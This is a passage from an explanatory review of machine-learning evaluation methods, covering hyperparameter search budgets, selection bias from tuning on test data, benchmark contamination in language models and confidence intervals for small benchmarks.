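Two curves from small searches can also cross by chance. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared the LSTM and MLP document classifiers on two samples of 25 trials each. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials according to the original formula, or after 13 according to the unbiased one. In the other sample, the LSTM never overtook the MLP, so the choice of sample mattered much more than the choice of formula.

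Researchers often measure this kind of uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores and records how much the result varies. It works badly for a maximum because resampling can't produce a score above the highest one observed, while another real trial could. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true expected best 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time for k = 20, even with 50 trials in each search.

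Lourie and colleagues instead derived bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find a band that contains F, the distribution of single-trial scores. The simplest one takes the observed share of scores at or below each value and adds and subtracts √(ln(2/α) / 2B), where α is the permitted chance of error. With 48 trials and 80% confidence, this is ±0.155.
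2. Raise both edges of the band to the power k. They now enclose the distribution of the best of k trials.
3. Find the score at which each edge reaches one half. These two scores are the limits for the median best score, which half of all k-trial searches would exceed.

They use the median because no finite set of trials can rule out an enormous but very improbable score, which could raise the mean by any amount. They also replace the simple band in the first step with one that is narrower at the extremes, where the best scores lie. When they simulated searches from 1,024 real trials of each of two language models, the final bands contained the true curve as often as intended.

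Lourie and colleagues compared DeBERTa with its successor DeBERTaV3, both fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 48 trials for each model, the 80% confidence bands did not overlap at any budget, which they treat as strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better. They tentatively call the evidence fair if the bands overlap but each excludes the other model's estimated curve, and weak if only one band does.

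Such bands need more trials than most papers run. With 48 trials, the lower edge of the simple band for F never rises above 0.845. The fourth power of 0.845 is 0.51, but the fifth is 0.43, which is below one half, so the band gives no upper limit on the median best score beyond four trials. The improved band gives a limit up to about seven trials. In general, putting an upper limit on the best of k trials at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 times k trials. Comparing two methods after 50 trials would therefore take more than 300 trials of each.

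The method also requires independent trials, so it doesn't apply to tuning by hand or to most adaptive searches.

### How quickly scores and rankings settle

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* indicates roughly how many trials are enough in practice. It studies offline policy learning, in which a program learns how to act from recorded data, without practising on the task. It compared up to ten algorithms on each of 114 datasets, with about 200 trials for most combinations, then examined what a smaller search would have found.

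On continuous-control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stopped once the scores levelled off could therefore have good models but rank the algorithms in the wrong order. This may be because the strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores, so a small late improvement could change their order. On Atari video games, by contrast, the ranking came close to its final form within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

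These numbers are a rough guide. The team judged each ranking by its agreement with the ranking from the full search, which is itself an estimate. Some trials also came from an adaptive search, so they were not independent.

Tuning changed the ranking of published algorithms too. On 49 of the datasets, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compares its own tuned runs with runs that used the original papers' code and recommended settings. The algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ with the recommended settings and above it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often ranks near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on continuous control and second on Atari, behind a variant of itself that trains only on the better recordings.

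Across the whole search, settings mattered more than seeds in most of the cases compared, but among the best quarter of settings, changing the setting and changing the seed had similar effects. It therefore makes sense to spend the first part of a budget on trying settings and the rest on repeating the chosen one with new seeds.

The team also looked for better default settings for researchers who can't run 25 trials. For each algorithm, they took the median value of each hyperparameter across the best 10% of trials on other tasks. They tested these defaults on 25 environments not used to choose them, scoring random behaviour as 0 and the performance in the recorded data as 1. The average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters, was 0.47 with a standard software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. The result of a comparison therefore depends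 heavily on where the defaults came from, even when nothing is tuned.

### How the search space can decide the result

An expected-best curve depends on the search space as well as the method. Lourie and colleagues point out that any method tunes quickly if its search space is small enough. If a researcher gives a new method a narrow range around a setting already known to work and gives the baseline a wide range, the new method will look better at small budgets even though both get the same number of trials.

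*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a different search space can also overturn a well-known result. Cooper and colleagues repeated an experiment that compared optimizers on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The original study had tuned the learning rate but left the other hyperparameters of Adam, a close relative of AdamW, at their defaults, and found Adam less accurate than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When Cooper and colleagues also tuned a constant in Adam called ε, the optimizers had practically the same accuracy. Significance tests did not reveal this problem, because they measured the variation between runs and not the effect of choosing another search space.

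Adam's update rule helps to explain the change. At each step, Adam moves the weights by an amount proportional to

m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of recent gradients (the slopes that show how the error responds to each weight) and √v is their typical size. The default ε is tiny, so each step is scaled by the size of the gradients. In a later search, Cooper and colleagues found that values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² worked best. At that size √v hardly matters, and Adam becomes almost the same as SGD with momentum, a common variant that also averages recent gradients. The wider search space therefore contained a close copy of one of Adam's competitors. The first experiment showed that Adam was worse with its usual ε, and the second showed that some value of ε removes the deficit. Both results can be true, but a paper that reported only "Adam is worse" or "Adam is as good" would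 hide the difference.

Cooper and colleagues call this problem hyperparameter deception, although it can happen without dishonesty. They imagine a demon with a computing budget of t that can choose any permitted search space and seed and discard any results it dislikes. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon can't make a researcher believe a claim in one case and its opposite in another.

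Their defence for random search is to run K × R trials, split them into R groups of K, and accept a claim only if every group supports it. They proved that this is safe when R is at least √(t·e^(γK)/K), where t is the demon's budget and γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. R grows only with the square root of t, so a researcher can in principle resist a demon with far more computing power.

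In practice, the guarantee can require a very large number of trials. Suppose K is 10 and one permitted distribution can make a given setting at most twice as likely as another does. If t is counted in trials, resisting a demon that can run a million trials takes about 100,000 trials. Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version. They ran 200 trials for each optimizer, then drew 11 results and recorded the majority verdict, repeating the draw 10,000 times. In 79% of the draws, the verdict was that SGD does not outperform Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would accept that verdict, while one who required 80% would draw no conclusion.

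The defence also prevents only contradictory conclusions, not wrong ones. If every permitted search space leaves out a method's good settings, all the groups can wrongly agree that another method is better. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats the team's more practical advice to explain how the search ranges were chosen, and adds that whether a choice is reasonable depends on what other researchers accept.

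The edge check described earlier can reveal ranges that are too narrow. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* applied it to whole searches, comparing how often the best 10% of trials and trials overall had at least one hyperparameter near the edge of its range. For the median algorithm, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for the algorithm CQL, which also came last on continuous control. The researchers then ran CQL's original code with its published settings and got similar scores, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its poor result.

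## Keeping the data used for choosing apart from the data used for scoring

Part of the winning score in a long search is luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. If a researcher publishes the winner's score on the same data used to choose it, the score includes that luck. This is the selection bias described earlier.

### How much luck a winner has

If 30 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, their measured accuracies on a test set of 200 items will still vary with the items sampled, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. The expected best of 30 independent draws is 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model should score about 85.8%. A researcher who publishes that score overstates the model's accuracy by 5.8 points, although the model is no better than the other 29. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points and the expected overstatement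 is 0.8 points. With 100 items, a common size for a small patient group, the expected overstatement is 8.2 points.

These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together. This shared part of the error doesn't affect which model wins. If the models' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

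m × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ),

where m depends on the number of models (2.04 for 30), p is their true accuracy and n is the number of test items. A correlation of 0.75 makes the last factor one half, so the excess falls to 2.9 points on 200 items and 0.4 on 10,000.

The formula also assumes that the models are equally good. If one model is truly ten points better than the rest, it will win on almost any large sample, and luck will add little to its score.

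The excess grows slowly with the number of models, as long as nobody uses the scores to build new ones. Going from 30 models to 10,000 raises m only from 2.04 to 3.85. Using the scores to build new models can make the excess much larger. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a researcher submits 400 sets of coin-flip answers. The best set will score about 54.7%. The researcher can then keep the sets that scored above 50%, reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote on each question. Each adjusted set is right about 51.3% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 69%. On new questions, the vote would still be right half the time.

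### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the model on a separate validation set. Luck in the test score then can't affect the choice, so the score is correct on average. However, this leaves less data for scoring. If a researcher has 1,000 labelled items and uses half of them for choosing, the standard error at 80% accuracy rises from 1.3 points to 1.8. A small validation set also makes the researcher more likely to pick the wrong model.

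Cross-validation gets more use out of the same data. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four and validates on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for validation. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared this with a single validation split on TabZilla, a benchmark of 36 tabular datasets, tuning each model with 100 trials under both schemes. Cross-validation almost always led to better test results, and it changed some comparisons. On one dataset, the single split made a simple neural network look worse than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, although the two could perform about equally well. On another, the single split wrongly put XGBoost behind.

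Better selection may not explain all of the improvement, because Tschalzev and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the five cross-validation models, which often helps by itself. Cross-validation also takes five times as much training. They left out four large datasets because running 100 trials with five folds each was infeasible.

The winner's cross-validation score is still biased, because the researcher picked the winner for that score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, warned that this bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. Nested cross-validation removes it by putting the whole search inside a second loop:

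1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside for scoring.
2. Run the full hyperparameter search on the other four parts, using cross-validation within them.
3. Retrain the winner on those four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer part and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation with 30 settings and five folds in both loops takes 755 training runs, against 150 for ordinary cross-validation. Tuning may select a different setting in each of the five outer rounds, so the average score describes the tuning procedure rather than any one model. The method suits small datasets and models that train quickly.

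Organizers who keep the test labels secret can limit what participants learn from their scores. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, shows a public score on one part of the hidden data during the contest and bases the final ranking on another part. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that Kaggle also restricts how often participants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it displays scores. The paper proposed a stricter leaderboard, which changes a participant's score only when a new entry clearly beats their previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that this leaderboard could still overfit severely on small samples.

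Even a secret test set becomes less reliable as more entries are scored on it. By 2024, ARC Prize, a competition on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If all those entries had been independent, each with a true accuracy of 50%, the best score would have been about 19 percentage points above that by chance. The real entries were neither independent nor equally good, so this figure only indicates how large the effect could be.

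*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a reusable holdout. The researcher never sees the held-out data, but sends each model to a program that compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out items. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The held-out data therefore stay useful for many more questions than usual, but the answers are less precise and the guarantee needs a large held-out set. Large neural networks would also reach the limit quickly, since they often fit their training data almost perfectly and the two accuracies then differ nearly every time.

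### Measuring the bias from tuning on the test set

Many researchers use none of these remedies, often because the official test labels are secret, which leaves only one labelled set for both choosing and scoring. Fregonara and colleagues list prominent examples. The official ImageNet training script in PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the evaluation images. The teams behind the language models BERT and RoBERTa chose models using the development data of GLUE, a collection of language tests, and reported scores on the same data.

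Their own experiment covered five benchmarks with eight network designs each. They made 30 runs for every design, each time drawing a new random training set and dividing the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set. In each run they trained 30 random settings, then compared the test scores of the setting that did best on the validation set and the setting that did best on the test set. Because the two sets had the same size and source, both winners should do equally well on new data on average, so the average difference in their test scores measures selection bias.

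| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average inflation, by design | Runs with no inflation | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% | none |
| CoLA (grammar) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | one neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | none |
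| RTE (logical inference) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | none |

The bias was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. Three trials were enough to detect it on four of the benchmarks, and about 13 were enough on CIFAR-10. For 30 independent and equally good models, the earlier formula predicts an excess of about 2.7 points on MRPC and 0.46 on CIFAR-10. The measured averages were 1.3 and 0.12, about half and a quarter of the predictions. A smaller excess is plausible because the trained models resembled each other and some settings really were better than others.

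Fregonara and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected. The winners chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% and those chosen on test data 86.12%, so the advantage disappeared. Tuning on the test set had inflated the scores without producing worse models.

### The case for reporting test tuning openly

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. The practice is already common, and textbooks that treat it as serious wrongdoing may encourage people to hide it. The inflation in scores was also small, falling below the standard deviation between repeated runs in 35 of the 40 combinations. Tuning every method on test data did not change which method won each benchmark.

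Their comparison with run-to-run variation is too lenient. Averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not bias. On MRPC, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.3 points, so the average of 30 runs has a standard error of only about 0.25, while the bias remains at 1.3.

The experiment also used random search. An adaptive search, including tuning by hand, can fit the test set more closely, as the coin-flip example shows in an extreme form. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To measure the largest possible gain, they also trained every network directly on the test items, which brought each one to between 98.9% and 100%. Random search achieved at most 9.6% of that gain.

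Each measurement covers a single search. On a popular benchmark, hundreds of groups tune on the same items over several years, and journals and conferences publish the best results. Running more random trials within one search doesn't reproduce this process.

The rankings are stable when every method uses the same selection rule, but mixing the two rules can reverse the order of the top two models on MRPC. The number of trials also matters. For a test set of MRPC's size, the formula predicts that a method tuned with 50 trials gains about 1.5 points more from luck than one tuned with five. Halving this to match the measured results still leaves about 0.7 points, which is as large as many published gains.

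Tuning every model on the test set preserves their ranking better than it preserves the size of a gain. On RTE, test tuning added 1.26 points to RoBERTa, the best model, and 2.81 to DistilBERT, the worst, so RoBERTa's lead shrank from 14.6 points to 13.0. That lead is far larger than the typical difference between a new method and its baseline. The two pairs of models that swapped ranks in the experiment were 0.30 and 0.14 points apart.

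Disclosing test tuning is clearly better than hiding it, because readers who know about the bias can allow for it. But researchers can usually avoid the bias by holding out part of the training data for validation, as in the new run of the forest-carbon baseline. Test tuning is easiest to defend when labelled data are too scarce to hold any out, every method gets the same search, and the paper claims only a ranking of the methods.

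### Rebuilt test sets and competition results

Years of reuse by a whole research community can be studied by collecting a fresh test set. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and scores fell while the order of the models hardly changed. To find out why scores fell, they split the drop into three parts. Let a be a model's true accuracy on the source of the old test images and a′ its true accuracy on the source of the new ones. Then

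old score − new score = (old score − a) + (a − a′) + (a′ − new score).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test set inflates the score on it. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new images are harder. The third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is almost certainly below two percentage points, so it can't explain a drop of 11 to 14 points.

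To separate the first two gaps, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Adaptivity should make newer models' scores fall further, because those models build on more years of tuning on the same test images. On CIFAR-10, newer models' scores fell less: the best model lost 2.9 points, while a method that predates modern networks lost 12.5. Recht and colleagues also nearly restored the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. Both results suggest that harder images caused most of the drop.

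An adaptivity gap of the same size in every model wouldn't affect the ranking, so this argument can't rule one out. It also doesn't show that the ranking holds for models with nearly equal scores. The model in first place on the old ImageNet test led the model in fourth by only 0.4 points, and on the new test it fell to third while the other rose to first.

Competitions allow a cleaner test because the public and final scores can come from the same source of data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, where many participants had repeatedly checked their progress on the public data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and final scores generally rise and fall together, although both vary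 considerably and some competitions show large differences between them.

Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) tries to explain why benchmarks have worked so well despite such risks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarizes the case against them: competition encourages gaming, and researchers may overfit to static test sets, so the scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. Hardt's emphasis on rankings partly answers these criticisms, because rankings can remain reliable even when scores are not, and the correlated errors described above help keep them reliable.

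### Test items already seen in training

A separate validation set doesn't help if the test items were in the model's original training data, a problem called contamination. Language models are trained on large collections of web pages, which often include published test questions and their answers.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorized benchmark problems by giving them only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly. On the AIME competition, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from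 2025. Wu and colleagues report similar results for the later Qwen3 models.

Separating the two kinds of data matters for the claim that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama gained little or got worse. Much of Qwen's gain came from scoring the starting model with a poor prompt. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

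They attribute the difference to how the training algorithm limits each update. The algorithm restrains changes of more than 20% in a word's probability, in either direction. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely words likelier. For a word with a probability of 0.5, both limits can take effect, and their effects roughly cancel. Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen gave high probability to the MATH-500 answers because it had memorized them.

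The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but the evidence that contamination caused the gain is weaker. The proposed mechanism would favour any answer to which a model already assigns high probability, whether memorized or not. The new problems also involve only arithmetic, unlike MATH-500, and the correct reward for them gave partial credit for close answers. New problems of the same kind as MATH-500 would be a better control.

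### When training on the test set hardly helps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each benchmark, one on the training problems and one, deliberately, on the test problems. They scored both versions on the test problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems |
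|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Direct access to the test problems added at most 0.4 points. The results were similar for a smaller Qwen model, for Llama-3-8B and for another training algorithm. Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen problems from the same benchmark no longer shows that a model trained this way can generalize.

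A more favourable interpretation is that this kind of reinforcement learning may memorize very little. If so, its gains on ordinary test problems contain little overfitting from that stage of training. The experiment doesn't show that earlier contamination is harmless. Chen and colleagues argue that leaked data can't explain their result because training still improved the models, but contaminated models can also improve, as Qwen2.5 did under random rewards.

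They contrast reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. On MATH, fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training problems gave 42.0%, while fine-tuning on the test problems gave 64.2%. This comparison is hard to interpret because both scores are below the untrained model's 68.8%. On HeadQA, the scores for fine-tuning on the test problems match the untrained models' scores to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

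Gains can shrink on problems unlike the training data. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training data than the last. The model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. That loss amounts to only two problems, but the gain shrank at every step.

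A model can also improve on a benchmark by becoming familiar with the type of task, even if it has seen none of the test items. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, control for this by letting every model practise the task before scoring it. After this practice, a base model nearly matched a version fine-tuned for reasoning. They suggest that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task. Their method needs no labelled training set, because the model practises on the benchmark's own questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct. The same questions are therefore used for training and scoring, although the model does not see the true answers.

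### Automated search on molecular data

AI agents can run long searches in which each experiment depends on earlier scores, so they can overfit a validation set faster than a person could. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement found by such agents remained on held-out data. The task was to predict 36 properties of drug-like molecules, such as how quickly the body clears them.

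The agents started from a strong baseline and could change only one thing in each search: how the program described the molecules, the code of the prediction model, or the training data, to which they could add outside measurements. They had about 100 trials for each kind of change on the largest group of properties and about 30 on the other two groups. The researchers then froze the version with the best validation score, retrained it, and scored it once on test molecules whose labels the agents had never seen. The figures below are average improvements relative to the baseline.

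| Benchmark group | Kind of change | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 properties) | Molecule description | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| | Model code | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| | Added data | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| MoleculeNet (10) | Molecule description | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| | Model code | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| | Added data | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Polaris (4) | Molecule description | 2.8% | −1.4% |
| | Model code | 6.6% | 4.2% |
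| | Added data | 2.2% | −1.9% |

For each property, Ning and colleagues used the kind of change that had done best on validation. From validation to test, the gains fell from 5.4% to 1.3% on TDC, from 2.7% to 1.1% on MoleculeNet and from 6.6% to 4.2% on Polaris, so between a quarter and two thirds of the validation gain remained. The test score improved on 21 of the 36 properties.

Validation scores also did not reliably show which kind of change worked best. On TDC, new model code had the largest validation gain, but added data had the largest test gain. Ning and colleagues attribute the model code's poor test result to choosing among about 100 trials using a small validation set. Consistent with that explanation, the model code's validation gain kept rising during the search while its test gain stayed near zero. On Polaris, added data made results worse, which they attribute to outside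 measurements that came from different laboratory tests and did not match the test molecules.

Added data could also have contaminated the test. An automatic filter rejected three outside files that contained 64% to 89% of the test molecules for the relevant property, and removed exact and near copies of test molecules from the rest. Some of the accepted data improved results substantially, including by 17% on the test for whether a particular liver enzyme breaks down a molecule. The Polaris files passed the same filter but made the test results worse.

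## Deciding whether a difference on a small benchmark is real

A new method's lead over a well-tuned baseline may be due to chance, even on properly separated test data. This risk is greatest on small tests such as the 30-question AIME, which many papers on language-model reasoning use.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model answers n independent questions once each, and its true accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar questions is p. The standard error of its score is

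√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, so chance typically shifts the score by nearly three questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

A difference between two models is even less certain, because both scores have sampling error. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 12.9 points here. The 95% interval for the difference would exclude zero only if one model led by more than 25 points.

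### Five sources of variation

The choice of questions is only one of the things that would change if someone repeated an experiment from the beginning.

| Source of variation | What would change in a repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The questions in the test | More questions |
| Sampled answers | The model's random choice of words | More answers per question, or more questions |
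| Training seed | The starting weights and the order of the examples | More training runs with new seeds |
| Data split | Which examples go into training and which into testing | More splits, with a new training run for each |
| Tuning | The setting that the search happens to find | More repeats of the whole search |

"Averaged over ten seeds" can mean ten training runs or ten sets of answers from one trained model. Ten sets of answers do not show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

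Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much repeated answers can help. Let x be a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance of x between questions and W is the average variance of a single answer. In Miller's example the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. On a 30-question test, the standard error would then fall from 9.1 points with one answer per question to 5.8 with ten. Even unlimited answers would reduce it only to 5.3, because there would still be only 30 questions. A researcher who treated the 300 answers as 300 independent questions would calculate 2.9 points, half the correct figure.

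Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives the same answer, doesn't reduce the standard error. Every question then scores either 0 or 1, and in Miller's true-or-false example the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 30 questions, the standard error would be back at 9.1 points, and only adding more questions could reduce it.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured the variation in results from training and data on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They changed one source of variation at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. They also repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each. On average, repeating the search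 caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

Most deep-learning papers that repeat their training runs vary only the starting weights. The runs then share their data and hyperparameters, so their errors are correlated. If one run has a variance of V and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of k runs has a variance of

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. In the experiments, 100 runs with different starting weights were no more informative than two runs that each repeated everything, including the hyperparameter search. When the 100 runs varied everything except the search, they were as informative as between two and 100 full repeats, depending on the task. These runs took 21 hours, while 100 full repeats took 1,070.

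### How often one method should win

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the probability of outperforming, P(A > B), which is the chance that method A scores higher than method B in one run of each. A researcher estimates it by pairing runs on the same data splits and counting the share of pairs that A wins. A must pass two tests:

1. The lower end of the confidence interval for P(A > B) is above 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
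2. The upper end is above a threshold that marks a worthwhile improvement, for which they suggest 0.75.

If A wins 16 of 20 pairs, the 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.95 and A passes both tests. If A wins 12 of 20, the interval starts at 0.40 and A fails the first test. If A wins 120 of 200, the interval is about 0.53 to 0.67, so A is probably better but not by enough to pass the second test. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about one standard deviation.

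They compared this criterion with common practice in simulations based on their five tasks. One rule accepted A if it led by at least as much as a typical published improvement. With one run of each method, this rule wrongly accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. With averages of 50 runs, it wrongly accepted fewer than 5% but missed about 90%, because the required lead stayed the same however precise the averages became. The probability criterion wrongly accepted about 5% and missed about 30%.

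Few groups can train a large language model 20 times, so a careful comparison at this scale is usually between two particular trained models, and the claim about the training method rests on a single run.

### Comparing two models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose a new model and a baseline each answer the same 100 questions once:

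| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 45 | 15 |
| New model wrong | 5 | 35 |

The new model scores 60% and the baseline 50%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 10-point difference a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from −3.7 to 23.7 points, which includes zero.

The paired calculation gives each question a value of 1 if only the new model got it right, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The average is still 10 points. The models differed on 20% of the questions, so the standard error falls to √((0.20 − 0.10²)/100), or 4.4 points. The interval is now 1.5 to 18.5 points.

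McNemar's test uses the same table without assuming a normal distribution. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 questions on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then be 4.1%, which is the p-value.

On a benchmark of 30 questions with one answer per question, the same test gives a p-value below 5% only if the new model leads by at least six questions, or 20 points. A lead of five gives 6.3% even if the baseline gets no question right that the new model gets wrong.

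Pairing takes no extra computing, but it requires the results for each question, so readers can't do it from a paper that publishes only average scores.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. MGSM, a mathematics test, repeats the same 250 problems in ten languages. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

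SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a group. If the model tends to succeed or fail on whole groups, these products are mostly positive and the standard error rises.

With real models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 as much as about 700. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the idea to planning, using earlier results to predict how precise an evaluation will be.

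### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Intervals based on the theorem were too narrow. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

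The failure is easiest to see near a perfect score. These are the 95% intervals for a test of 15 questions, the length of one of the two papers that make up a year's AIME:

| Correct answers | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28% to 79% | 30% to 75% | 27% to 79% |
| 14 | 81% to 106% | 70% to 99% | 68% to 99.8% |
| 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 78% to 100% |

The normal interval for 14 correct answers includes impossible accuracies, and the one for 15 implies complete certainty. Both problems arise because the normal method calculates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy θ that satisfies

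|observed score − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n),

so the standard error comes from θ. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains the truth at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

The bootstrap, which works badly for the best score of a search, doesn't fix the problem here either. The researcher resamples the test questions thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. If a model got all 15 questions right, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval again has no width. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow even with 10,000 resamples. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for complicated scores on large tests, if the researcher resamples related questions as whole groups.

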